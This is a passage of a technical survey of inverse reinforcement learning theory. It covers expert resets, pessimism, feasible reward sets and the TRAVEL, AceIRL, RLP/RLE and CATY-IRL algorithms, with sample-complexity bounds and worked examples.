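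In every round of ordinary IRL, the learner must search the tree for the leaf that currently has the reward. With two actions per step and H = 20, a full search takes about 21 million steps, and the next round may move the reward to another leaf. With A actions per step, any algorithm of this type can need on the order of A^H steps to come within half of the expert's reward. The difficulty comes from the search inside IRL, since behavior cloning can imitate the expert here after one demonstration.

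Expert resets remove the search. An algorithm called MMDP ("moment matching by dynamic programming") trains one policy per step and works backward from the end:

1. Put the learner in the expert's state at step 20, just above the leaves. Try both actions and train the last policy on the results. Only "left" matches the expert under every candidate reward.
2. Put it in the expert's state at step 19, try both actions, and follow the policy for step 20 to the end.
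3. Continue up to the first step.

At each step the learner tries two actions and then plays the episode to its end, which takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 environment steps in total. This learner might never find a reward on a leaf at the far right of the tree, but it doesn't need to, because the expert doesn't collect that reward either and the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward function.

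In general, MMDP needs at most on the order of

log(n_R n_Π/δ) · H³A²/ε′²

environment steps for each of its H policies, where ε′ is the training error it can tolerate. The total is polynomial in H but large. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5 on the tree, ε′ must be 0.5/H², and the bound then grows at least like H⁸. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than the cost of a full search only when the tree has more than about 50 levels. The 420 steps are possible because nothing in the tree is random.

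A second algorithm, NRMM ("no-regret moment matching"), trains a single policy for all steps. It picks a step at random, puts the learner in one of the expert's states for that step, takes a random action there, and follows the previous policy until the end of the episode. Each round has the same polynomial bound, but the number of rounds depends on the problem.

### The quadratic price, and FILTER

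A learner that practices from the expert's states doesn't find out how often it fails to reach them. Suppose again that a car swerves off the road at the first step with probability 0.1 and never recovers. If practice episodes start at a random one of 100 steps, only one in a hundred begins at the first step, so the training error is 0.001 per step. In use, every episode begins there, and the loss is still 10. With resets, a training error of ε′ can therefore lead to a loss as high as ε′H², as for behavior cloning, and both algorithms reach this limit in such an environment. If practice always begins at the usual start, the car swerves in about one in ten practice episodes, and the loss is at most H times the training error.

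Resets can still be better than cloning because the learner sees the consequences of an action under its own later policies. The 2023 paper describes a track with three lanes where the expert stays in the middle and the learner must avoid the bottom lane. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step slips down one lane with probability 0.1 and its later policies drive straight. A clone goes straight at the first step, as the expert does, and loses 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 over an episode of 100 steps. MMDP learns to move up at the first step, so a later slip only takes it to the middle lane and it loses nothing. This works only if the candidate rewards treat the top and middle lanes alike, because a reward for the middle lane alone would penalize the detour.

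FILTER ("fast inverted loop training via expert resets") combines the two ways of practising. With probability α, an episode starts in one of the expert's states, and otherwise it starts as usual. Let ε′ be the training error with resets and ε″ the error measured from the usual start. FILTER then produces a policy with a loss of at most

min(ε′H², ε″H).

The designer can lower α from 1 to 0 during training, so that the learner finds a rough policy quickly and then refines it, or leave it at 0.5. The bound doesn't determine how small the two errors become for a given α. According to the paper, a small error on a mixture of starting states doesn't imply a useful bound on the error for either part of the mixture.

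The experiments covered three walking and running tasks and two mazes, with 25 demonstrations for each. Behavior cloning would otherwise have matched the expert, so in the walking and running tasks the simulator sometimes replaced the learner's action, but not the expert's, with a random one. On four of the five tasks, two versions of FILTER beat cloning and found strong policies in fewer environment steps than the same method without resets. The comparison with the method without resets is fairer, since the random actions push a clone into states that the demonstrations don't contain. An α of 0.5 worked best for walking and running, and always starting from an expert state (α = 1) worked best in the mazes, where finding the way is the main difficulty. The paper recommends a higher α for tasks that are harder to explore.

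### Pessimism in place of resets

Expert resets are not always possible. A robot learning a backflip, for example, can't start practising in mid-air. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* looks for ways to use the expert's states without resets. One simple way is to store the demonstrations among the learner's own practice data, so that it sees actions with a high reward from the start. On four simulated bodies, a learner with the demonstrations reached 90% of the expert's score after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps. Without them, it took 331 rounds on one body and did not reach 90% on the other three. Even with the demonstrations, the learner may search every leaf of the tree, because it doesn't know that the paths it hasn't tried are worthless.

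The paper therefore uses methods from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data alone. These pessimistic methods assign low values to actions that the data don't contain. In the tree, "right" never appears in the expert's data, so it gets the lowest possible value and the learner goes left without a search. The learner still runs its own episodes and adds them to the data, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. Pessimism requires less of the environment than resets do, since the learner needs only the usual start, but it still relies on the demonstrations to show which paths are worth taking.

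### Demonstrations and steps for each form of access

The counts in the table omit constants and logarithms, except logarithms of class sizes. The first three rows are for a finite number of states, a deterministic expert and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In the fourth row, the total reward of an episode is at most 1. In the last row, ε′ is the training error, and the loss can be as large as ε′H².

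| Form of access | Demonstrations needed | Environment steps needed | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only (behavior cloning) | SH²/ε | None | Information on how to recover from a mistake |
| Known dynamics (Mimic-MD) | SH^(3/2)/ε | None | The expert's choices in unseen states, where the dynamics don't reveal them |
| Simulator access, finite number of states (Xu and colleagues) | SH^(3/2)/ε | H⁴S²A/ε² | The same choices of the expert |
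| Simulator access, classes of rewards and models (Li and colleagues) | σ_E² log(n_R)/ε² + log(n_R)/ε | H × {[1 + σ²(d log n_P + log n_R)]/ε² + (d log n_P + log n_R)/ε} | On the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations in the worst case |
| Expert resets (MMDP) | Enough to sample the expert's states at every step | H⁴A² log(n_R n_Π/δ)/ε′² | Practice from the usual start, which keeps errors from compounding |

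## 2021–2023: Recovering rewards when any state can be sampled

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied how accurately a learner can estimate the whole feasible reward set. They used the whole set because suboptimality doesn't measure how well a learner has recovered the reward itself. Distance to the expert's true reward doesn't work either, because other rewards explain the same behavior equally well, as rewards A and B did on the keypad grid.

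The learner had a generative model that also returned the expert's action in any state the learner chose. Demonstrations alone would not be enough, because a feasible reward must make the expert's action optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches.

### A formula for every feasible reward

A robot acts for two steps in a building with a workshop and a corridor. In either room it can stay or try the door, which moves it to the other room with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. The expert tries the door when in the corridor and stays when in the workshop.

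The 2021 paper proves that a reward is feasible exactly when one can write it as a shaping term minus a penalty. With a finite horizon, the formula is

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s′ p_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − ζ_h(s, a).

V_h(s) can take any value, except that V is zero after the last step. The penalty ζ_h(s, a) is zero for actions that the expert takes and zero or more for actions that the expert avoids. V is the expert's value function under r, and ζ is how much the robot loses by taking the avoided action once.

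For example, let V be 2 for the workshop and 0.8 for the corridor at step 1, and 1 and 0 at step 2. Set the penalty to 0.8 for both avoided actions at step 1 and to zero at step 2. The rewards at step 1 are then:

| Room and action | V_1 minus expected V_2 | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, try the door | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | none | 0 |
| Corridor, stay | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Workshop, stay | 2 − 1 = 1 | none | 1 |
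| Workshop, try the door | 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

At step 2 the reward is 1 in the workshop and 0 in the corridor, so these choices give a reward of 1 for every step that the robot begins in the workshop. Without the penalty for staying in the corridor, that action would earn 0.8 immediately, and the expert would do equally well by staying there. Any penalty between 0 and 1.8 keeps this reward feasible and between −1 and 1.

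The reward consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of room, action and step. The formula replaces them with four values of V and four penalties. The set of feasible rewards is so large because the only requirement is that the penalties aren't negative.

### From estimation errors to reward errors

The learner doesn't know in advance how often the door opens or what the expert does. If the door opens nine times in ten tries, the learner estimates the probability as 0.9. With the same V and ζ, the formula gives −0.1 for trying the door in the corridor and 1.1 for trying it in the workshop. Both are off by 0.1, which is the error in the probability times the difference in V_2 between the rooms. In a longer episode, V can differ by much more between states, so the same error in the dynamics can cause a larger error in the reward.

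If the learner mistakenly believed that the expert stays in the corridor, it would have to set the penalty for staying there to zero, and the reward for staying would be off by 0.8. The penalty depends on whether the expert ever takes an action, not on how often. A deterministic expert therefore has to give only one label per state and step, four in this example, but an expert who randomizes has to give more because the learner can easily miss a rare action.

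Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated this in terms of sets of rewards. They define the distance between two rewards as the largest difference between them at any state, action and step. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of rewards is the farthest that any reward in either set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other. Both directions are needed because a learner that returned every possible reward would include the right ones along with the wrong ones.

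Their theorem allows only rewards between −1 and 1, so the 1.1 above is out of range. Dividing the whole estimated reward by 1.1 fixes this, since scaling keeps a reward feasible, and leaves an error of about 0.09. In general, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the number of steps left times the estimation error. That error is the summed difference in transition probabilities, plus 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert takes the action. For the door, ρ is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound is 0.57, which is valid but loose.

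The guarantee fails if the reward can depend only on the state, as many IRL methods assume. For example, an expert might choose between two levers. The expert's lever leads to a green room with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to a red room, while the other lever leads to each equally often. Any state-only reward that explains this choice must be at least as high for green as for red. If the learner estimates the first probability as slightly below one half, its feasible rewards must be at least as high for red as for green. The reward of 1 for green and −1 for red is then at least 1 away from every estimated reward, however small the estimation error. If rewards could depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's lever would make up for the error.

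In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) use a stricter measure of error than the Hausdorff distance. They compare the two rewards that the true and estimated formulas produce from the same V and ζ, and note that the field has not agreed on a measure. They also show that a policy trained on a reward recovered with error ε may lose on the order of Hε under the true reward.

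### TRAVEL: sampling for a known target

The 2021 paper has a narrower aim. The learner samples a source environment to recover a reward for a target environment with the same states and actions and known dynamics. Episodes don't end, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, so 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. The target has its own discount factor γ′.

The algorithm, TRAVEL ("transferable reward active IRL"), works in rounds:

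1. Estimate the source dynamics and the expert's policy, and let any IRL method pick one reward from the estimated feasible set.
2. Work out how uncertain the reward still is for each state and action. This uncertainty shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples there.
3. Find the policies that are nearly optimal in the target under the chosen reward.
4. Distribute the next batch of samples so that the total uncertainty along the worst of these policies is as small as possible.
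5. Stop when that total is at most ε.

Uniform sampling, which treats every state and action alike, needs on the order of γ²R²/[(1 − γ)²(1 − γ′)²ε²] samples for each pair, where R is the largest reward. TRAVEL needs at most on the order of

γ²R²/[(1 − γ)²ε²] × min{ 1/(1 − γ′)², ε_prev²/Δ(s, a)² },

again up to logarithms. Here ε_prev is the accuracy before the last round, and Δ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once in the target, under the feasible reward closest to the one that the IRL method chose. With both discount factors at 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, uniform sampling takes about 810,000 samples per pair, ignoring constants. If ε_prev is 0.2, TRAVEL takes about 324 for an action that loses 1. It saves nothing on actions that lose less than 0.02, and nothing anywhere if the IRL method picks a reward of zero.

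Large batches make TRAVEL's allocation of samples nearly uniform, while small ones require many rounds. On a chain of six states with ten actions, uniform sampling did better at first, but TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with fewer than half as many samples.

The transfer theory assumes that every reward that is feasible in the source is also feasible in the target. Metelli and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because watching the expert in one environment shows which action is best but not how much worse the others are. This is a very strong assumption, since it forces a deterministic expert to act the same way in both environments. A reward of 0 for the expert's action in each state and −1 for any other action explains the source expert whatever the dynamics, but it explains the target expert only if that expert chooses the same actions. A learner that has recorded the expert's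 action in each source state therefore already has the right policy for the target and doesn't need a reward.

The paper's transfer experiment falls outside this case. On a three-by-three grid, an obstacle in the middle turned the robot back with probability 0.8 in the source and between 0 and 0.8 in the targets, so the best route could change. A cloned policy did worse the more the target differed from the source. TRAVEL, combined with an IRL method that favours large gaps between actions, found rewards that led to an optimal policy. The experiments used state-only rewards, which exclude a reward for copying the expert, but under this restriction a small error in the dynamics can greatly change the feasible set. The alternative is to choose several environments, as Amin and Singh proposed.

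### How many samples the whole set requires

For the full feasible set, the 2023 paper proves a lower bound. Any algorithm that brings the Hausdorff distance below ε with probability 1 − δ needs, on some problem, an expected number of samples on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S).

If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ in the bound. The proof first assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy, so the samples are all calls to the simulator. With S = 50, A = 5, H = 20, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound, including constants, is about 2.4 million calls. A deterministic expert has to give only 1,000 labels.

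The term with log(1/δ) comes from a problem in which one action may be slightly better than the expert's. In one state, the expert always takes the same action, which leads to a good or a bad room with equal probability, and the robot stays there for the rest of the episode. All other actions do the same, except that one of them may reach the good room with probability 0.501. If the good room gives a reward of 1 per step, the bad room gives −1 and 100 steps remain, that action is worth 0.2 more. The expert's choice is then optimal only if its immediate reward is at least 0.2 higher. Missing the better action therefore shifts the set of rewards consistent with the expert by about 0.1, and telling 0.501 from 0.5 takes on the order of a million tries. Since the better action can be any of the A actions, in any state and at almost any step, the learner has to test them all.

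The term with S comes from a problem in which the expert's action leads to each of many next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less. The feasible set includes rewards that favour any half of the states, so the learner must find out which half each action makes more likely. The number of possible halves grows exponentially with S, which adds a factor of S to the sample count. If the reward were fixed in advance, the learner would need only one number per action, the average of V over the next states. The 2021 bound for uniform sampling doesn't have the factor of S because it fixes the rewards to compare.

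The sample complexity of uniform sampling grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm US-IRL takes one sample for every state, action and step, updates its estimate of the dynamics, and repeats until its error bound is below ε everywhere. The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, and in the example above the upper bound is on the order of a trillion samples.

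The lower bound covers every sampling rule, including those that use earlier answers to decide where to sample next, so in the worst case an adaptive learner can't improve on uniform sampling by more than constants and logarithms. It has no particular states to focus on, because the better action can be anywhere and the Hausdorff distance counts an error in a rarely visited state as much as any other. Late steps need fewer samples, since fewer rewards depend on them. Allocating samples in proportion to the square of the number of steps left would reduce the total to about 36% of the uniform total when H = 20, but this allocation doesn't depend on the data.

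TRAVEL can save more samples because it measures the error only for particular rewards and for policies that do well in the target. The number saved depends on the gaps Δ, which are defined only after the learner has chosen a reward. Metelli and colleagues leave open what could replace these gaps in a bound for the whole set of feasible rewards. The worst-case result also depends on the generative model. Without one, some states may be almost impossible to reach, so methods such as AceIRL (2022) weight the error at each state by how often a policy can visit it.

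*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gave an earlier lower bound on the order of S log S samples, or about 200 for 50 states. It applies to problems with two actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and a clear margin between the actions. The learner only has to identify the right reward from a finite list, so the bound doesn't depend on an accuracy ε or the episode length.

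### Experts who are known to be worse

Extra samples can't shrink the true feasible set, so some researchers add information from less skilled experts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learner sees an optimal expert and several others, and knows an upper limit on how much worse than the optimal expert each of the others performs.

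In the building with two rooms, suppose an apprentice stays in the corridor at step 1 and otherwise acts like the expert. Starting from the corridor, the apprentice's loss equals the penalty for staying there. If the learner knows that this loss is at most 0.5, the penalty must lie between 0 and 0.5 instead of between 0 and 1.8. That rules out the reward of 1 per step in the workshop, which requires a penalty of 0.8. A limit on the loss adds no information if the apprentice acts just like the expert or if the limit is very high.

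Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set takes at least as many samples as with one expert, and more labels from the apprentices if they randomize and take some actions rarely. Uniform sampling is again optimal up to logarithmic factors when the apprentices' losses are small enough.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, learn from demonstrators who may be suboptimal by keeping the rewards under which each one loses no more than a declared amount. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set of rewards, and is guaranteed to shrink it if the demonstrator's declared loss is less than the share of time spent on new state-action pairs divided by the number of pairs already seen. With 50 pairs seen and 20% of the time spent on new ones, the limit is 0.004. This is demanding because the paper's rewards sum to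 1, so the average reward over 250 pairs is also 0.004.

The remaining ambiguity about the reward is small if some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal expert and their declared losses are small. It can also be small when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if for every badly wrong reward some demonstrator's declared loss is accurate enough to exclude it. But a declared loss that is too low can exclude the true reward. These theorems treat the demonstrators' behavior as known exactly, so they bound the ambiguity but not the number of demonstrations needed.

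## 2022–2024: AceIRL and exploration when the dynamics are unknown

The sample counts for TRAVEL and uniform sampling assume a generative model, but a robot usually has to reach a state before it can see what an action does there or ask the expert about it. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) studied this harder problem in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, AceIRL, was to their knowledge the first active IRL method with sample-complexity bounds that did not need a generative model.

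### Four paths from a crossing

In their example, a robot stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object. At every step it sees where its move takes it, and the expert tells it which move is best. The expert recommends the path to a carrot, although another path leads to a treasure.

The expert may give this advice even if it values the treasure more than the carrot. Suppose the robot would reach the carrot nine times in ten and the treasure one time in ten. The expert then recommends the carrot as long as the treasure is worth less than nine times as much. A robot that assumes all paths are equally easy would wrongly conclude that the carrot is worth at least as much as the treasure. To find out which rewards explain the advice, the robot also has to try paths that the expert advises against.

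The simulated version, called Four Paths, has four paths of ten states each that meet at a crossing, for a total of 41 states. An episode lasts 20 steps. Each direction has its own failure probability between 0 and 0.3, and a failed move takes the robot the opposite way. One path is chosen at random, and its last state gives a reward of 1 per step. With a failure probability of 0.3, the robot advances 0.4 states per step on average, or 8 states in an episode, so it often runs out of time before it reaches the end.

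### Judging rewards by the policies they produce

The Hausdorff distance compares rewards number by number in every state. Lindner and colleagues instead compare the policies that the rewards lead to, measuring the loss from the start state. They require two things:

- For every reward that explains the expert in the true environment, the learner's set contains a reward that leads to a good policy. If the learner plans with that reward in its estimated environment, the resulting policy loses at most ε under the true reward.
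- For every reward in the learner's set, some truly feasible reward exists under which the learner's policy loses at most ε.

The first condition stops the learner from missing rewards, and the second stops it from returning too many. Mistakes about states the robot can hardly reach have little effect on either condition.

### From visit counts to an error bound

AceIRL keeps a width for every combination of state, action and step, which limits how far the recovered reward can be from a true one there:

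C_h(s, a) = (H − h) R · min{1, 2√(2ℓ/n)}.

Here n is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s at step h, R is the largest reward per step, and ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ). Steps start at 0, so H − h is the number of steps left. The widths add up along a route, which gives the error bound

E_h(s, a) = C_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) max_a′ E_{h+1}(s′, a′),

capped at (H − h)R, where P̂ holds the estimated transition probabilities. For example, suppose an action has a width of 0.5 and leads with probability 0.8 to a state whose largest bound is 2, and otherwise to one whose largest bound is 6. Its own bound is 0.5 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.3. The more uncertain state adds less because the robot rarely gets there.

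The learner's loss is at most 4E, where E is the largest bound at the start. Using the estimated dynamics instead of the true ones changes the values of the expert's policy and the learner's policy by at most E each. Using the recovered reward instead of the true one changes each value by at most another E. The learner stops once 4E is at most ε.

The greedy version of AceIRL treats the widths as a reward. In each round it finds the policy that maximizes this reward, runs it for N_E episodes and updates the widths. Since the widths depend only on visit counts, the expert's answers don't influence where the robot goes. Lindner and colleagues note that the method is essentially an existing algorithm for reward-free exploration, in which a learner explores without any reward and must afterwards be able to find a good policy for any reward it is given.

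### Planning a whole round of exploration

The greedy version wastes episodes when a round is long. If one path is the most uncertain, the robot may walk it in all 50 episodes of a round, although it learns much less from the last visits than from the first.

The full version predicts how much each exploration policy would shrink the widths. It multiplies the policy's probability of visiting a state and action by the number of episodes in the round, and adds the result to n. If the robot has tried an action 25 times, a policy that tries it in half of 50 episodes would shrink the width by about 29%. A policy that tries it in every episode would double the number of new visits but shrink the width by only 42%.

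The full version of AceIRL also excludes clearly bad policies. It uses any IRL method to choose one reward from the current feasible set, then keeps only the policies whose loss under that reward, in the estimated environment, is at most ten times the current error bound. With high probability, these include the optimal policies for both the true and the recovered rewards. AceIRL then explores with the policy that minimizes the largest predicted error among the policies it kept. Finding this exploration policy is a convex optimization problem over visit frequencies, which standard software can solve.

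### The two terms of the bound

Up to logarithms, the full version needs at most the smaller of

H⁵R²SA/ε² and H⁴R²SA · ε_prev²/(Δ²ε²)

environment steps, with one label at each step. Here ε_prev is the same as in TRAVEL's bound, and Δ is the smallest loss from one wrong action, measured in the learner's own environment instead of a target.

The greedy version also achieves the first term, which equals the bound that Lindner and colleagues prove for uniform sampling with a generative model. Their worst-case bound therefore doesn't increase when the learner has to reach states by acting in the environment. The second term is smaller than the first when the gap Δ exceeds ε_prev/√H. With H = 20 and ε_prev = 0.2, that threshold is about 0.045, and a gap of 0.5 makes the second term 125 times smaller than the first. Short rounds keep ε_prev close to ε, but the learner has to solve the optimization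 problem more often.

The second term is flawed because Δ, as written, is a minimum over all actions, including the expert's own, and an optimal action always has a gap of zero. The proof requires every width to fall below a fraction of the action's gap, which is impossible with any amount of data when the gap is zero. A repaired bound would have to treat optimal actions separately, as TRAVEL's bound does by taking the smaller term for each state and action.

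### Experiments

Lindner and colleagues counted the steps until the learner's loss fell below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies. They used a deterministic expert and averaged the results over 50 runs. The version of TRAVEL in the table used the estimated environment as its target.

| Environment | Uniform sampling, generative model | TRAVEL, generative model | Random exploration | AceIRL, greedy | AceIRL, full |
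|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths, 50 episodes per round | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Four Paths, 200 episodes per round | same | 4,000 | same | 52,000 | 16,160 |
| Double Chain, 50 episodes per round | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Double Chain, 200 episodes per round | same | 4,000 | same | 37,200 | 20,400 |
| Random environments, 9 states | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |
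| Chain of 6 states | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Three-by-three grid | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |

With 50 episodes per round, the full version needed about 60% as many steps as random exploration on Four Paths and about half as many on Double Chain. Double Chain is a row of 31 states with the start in the middle and the reward at one end. A robot that moves at random gets from the start to the reward in only about one episode in 2,500, which leaves much room for planned exploration to do better. The greedy version did worse than random exploration on Four Paths, which suggests that predicting the effect of a whole round helps. With 200 episodes per round, the full version lost most of its advantage.

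AceIRL gained little or nothing in the last three environments, with one episode per round. These environments have at most nine states, and every method reached the threshold within about five episodes on the random environments and the grid.

Having to travel to states took more steps in practice than querying them directly, even though the worst-case bounds are equal. On Four Paths, the full version of AceIRL needed almost six times as many steps as uniform sampling with a generative model.

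The expert labels every step, so 10,780 steps use 10,780 labels, but if the expert is deterministic, at most 41 × 20 = 820 of the labels on Four Paths can be new. The other steps can only teach the learner about the dynamics. The learner also could not have known that it was finished, because the formula would still give a width of about 12 out of a possible 20 at the start of an episode, even if the learner had taken the same first action in all 539 episodes. The experiments therefore show how soon the learner has a good policy, but not how soon it can guarantee one.

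### Why the bound has no S²

The minimax lower bound of Metelli and colleagues for the whole feasible set grows as H³S²A/ε² when there are many states. With S = 1,000, H = 20 and R = 1, it is 2.5 times larger than AceIRL's first term, ignoring constants. The lower bound can exceed AceIRL's upper bound because the two use different accuracy criteria.

The lower bound has an extra factor of S because, to get the rewards right in every state, the learner must find out which next states each action makes slightly more likely. AceIRL's criterion doesn't require this, because the learner uses its recovered reward together with its estimated dynamics, and the resulting policy can still be right if both contain the same mistake.

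Zhao and colleagues show that if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, its error under AceIRL's criterion is zero, however wrong its estimate of the dynamics is. If the true and estimated environments have the same value function V and the same penalties ζ, the different dynamics change the resulting rewards, but the optimal actions in both are exactly those with a penalty of zero. In one of their examples, every action in the true environment leads to state 1, while the learner believes that every action leads to state 2. The error is 0 under AceIRL's criterion and at least 1 under Zhao and colleagues' measure, which compares the rewards themselves.

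If the expert is deterministic, a learner can therefore meet AceIRL's criterion with one label per state and step, without learning anything about the dynamics. This undermines the four-paths example, in which the robot was supposed to find out how hard each path is.

Zhao and colleagues also find a gap in AceIRL's proof. The widths rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error in the estimated average of one fixed function V. But the feasible set contains rewards for infinitely many V, so the widths must hold for all of them at once. Suppose an action leads to each of 10,000 states with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. About 37% of the states will be missing from its data. If V takes its maximum value at the missing states and is zero elsewhere, its true average is 37% of the maximum, but its estimated average is zero. With 5 actions, 20 steps and δ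 = 0.05, AceIRL's width is only about 18% of the maximum.

With this corrected, Zhao and colleagues put the sample complexity of AceIRL at

H⁴S²A/ε² + H²SA/(p_min ε)

episodes, where p_min is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any of its actions. The original bound corresponds to H⁴SA/ε² episodes, so the correction adds a factor of S. It applies to AceIRL's method of estimating the dynamics, and nobody has shown that a learner needs this many episodes to meet AceIRL's criterion. Metelli and colleagues point out a separate problem: the reward that AceIRL's analysis constructs from the estimates can fall outside the allowed range.

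### Learning a reward from recorded episodes

Zhao and colleagues also asked what a learner can do with only recorded episodes, which any policy may have produced. For each recorded state, the learner is told either the expert's action or whether the expert would ever take the recorded action.

Their algorithm, RLP ("reward learning with pessimism"), estimates the dynamics and the expert's policy, puts them into the formula for feasible rewards, and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate. For an action that never appears in the recording, the penalty is on the order of H. With high probability, the recovered reward is never higher than the true one for the same V and ζ. This matters because a planner maximizes reward and would favor any action whose reward the learner had overestimated. If the recovered reward is also accurate to within ε along the expert's route, a policy that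 is optimal for it loses at most ε under the true reward.

RLP needs on the order of

H⁴SC* log 𝒩/ε²

episodes, plus a term that matters less as ε shrinks. C* measures how much more often the policy used for evaluation takes each action than the recording does, averaged over states and steps. The factor log 𝒩 depends on how many pairs of V and ζ the guarantee must cover. For a finite list it is at most the logarithm of the list's length, and for all possible pairs it is on the order of S.

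If the recording consists of expert demonstrations and the learner needs accuracy only along the expert's route, C* is 1 and H³ replaces H⁴. With S = 50, H = 20 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the learner needs about 20 million demonstrations to cover all pairs and about 2.8 million to cover a list of 1,000. Behavior cloning needs about 20,000 by its worst-case bound, but it returns only a policy. A reward learned from demonstrations alone adds little to that policy, because its large penalties on every action the expert didn't take mostly lead a planner to copy the expert.

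The lower bound for this setting is on the order of H²SC* min{S, A}/ε² episodes. When there are at least as many actions as states, it matches the upper bound for all pairs except in its dependence on the horizon.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

When the learner can run its own episodes, Zhao and colleagues use a second algorithm, RLE ("reward learning with exploration"), which works in two stages:

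1. Explore without the expert, and find a mixture of policies that visits every state and action often enough, relative to how often any policy could.
2. Run this mixture for K episodes, collect the expert's answers, and give the data to RLP.

RLE needs on the order of H⁴SA log 𝒩/ε² episodes, again plus a smaller term. This matches the corrected count for AceIRL if the guarantee covers all pairs, but RLE also guarantees that the rewards themselves are accurate, as measured by the value of every possible policy. RLE needs no labels during its first stage, whereas AceIRL collects one at every step.

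The theorem holds only for ε of at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 10⁻²⁵ for an environment the size of Four Paths. It therefore shows how the episode count grows as ε approaches zero, but is of little use for predicting the count in any realistic experiment. The lower bound is on the order of H³SA min{S, A}/ε² episodes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, not much harder than standard reinforcement learning.

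### Many states, few features

All these counts grow with the number of states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, therefore studied linear Markov decision processes. The learner knows d features φ(s, a) for every state and action, and both the transition probabilities and the reward are linear in them:

p_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ_h(s′) and r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h.

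The learner doesn't know μ_h or θ_h. In ordinary reinforcement learning, this structure means the sample complexity can depend on the number of features instead of the number of states.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that any algorithm that estimates the feasible set needs a number of expert labels on the order of S, the number of states, when rewards are linear in the features. This holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can ask about any state. Suppose an episode has one step and starts in one of 1,000 equally likely states. The features only indicate whether the robot goes left or right, so a linear reward gives each action the same value in every state. If the expert always goes left, the feasible set contains every linear reward under which left is at least as good as right. If the expert goes right in one state and left in the rest, only rewards that are equal for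 both actions remain. The learner has to check nearly every state to rule out such an exception.

Linear features can also make the feasible set useless. If no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the other actions at any step, the only feasible linear reward is zero everywhere.

If the learner already knows the expert's policy and which states it visits, reward-free exploration recovers the feasible set after at most about H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features. This bound does not depend on the number of states. In this setting, then, large state spaces require more episodes only because the learner has to find out what the expert does in them.

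Lazzati and colleagues respond by dropping the requirement that a reward make the expert exactly optimal. They measure how compatible the reward is with the expert's behavior, meaning how little the expert loses under it compared with the best policy. In the example with one exception, the expert loses only 0.001 on average under a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, so that reward is almost perfectly compatible, although the feasible set excludes it. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment and then classifies candidate rewards as compatible or not. In linear decision processes, its sample complexity doesn't depend on the number of states, and the algorithm doesn't need the expert's policy in advance.

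With a finite number of states and no linear structure, CATY-IRL needs on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm for this classification task can do better by more than logarithmic factors. They prove a lower bound of the same order for reward-free exploration, a factor of H higher than the best previous one. In the worst case, a learner that has demonstrations and must classify every candidate reward therefore has to explore about as much as one that has never seen the expert and must prepare for any reward.

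## 2024: A sharper analysis of behavior cloning

In the tabular results of 2020 and 2021, an offline learner's loss grows like H² if the expert's rule can change at every step, and like H if the expert follows one linear rule throughout the episode. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that the better rate does not require a linear rule. For a deterministic expert and any finite policy class Π that contains the expert's policy, they proved that behavior cloning with n demonstrations loses at most on the order of R log|Π|/n, where R is the largest total reward of an episode. The episode length H does not appear in this bound, although researchers had believed since 2010 that cloning's loss grows quadratically with it.

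### Two tight bounds that don't combine

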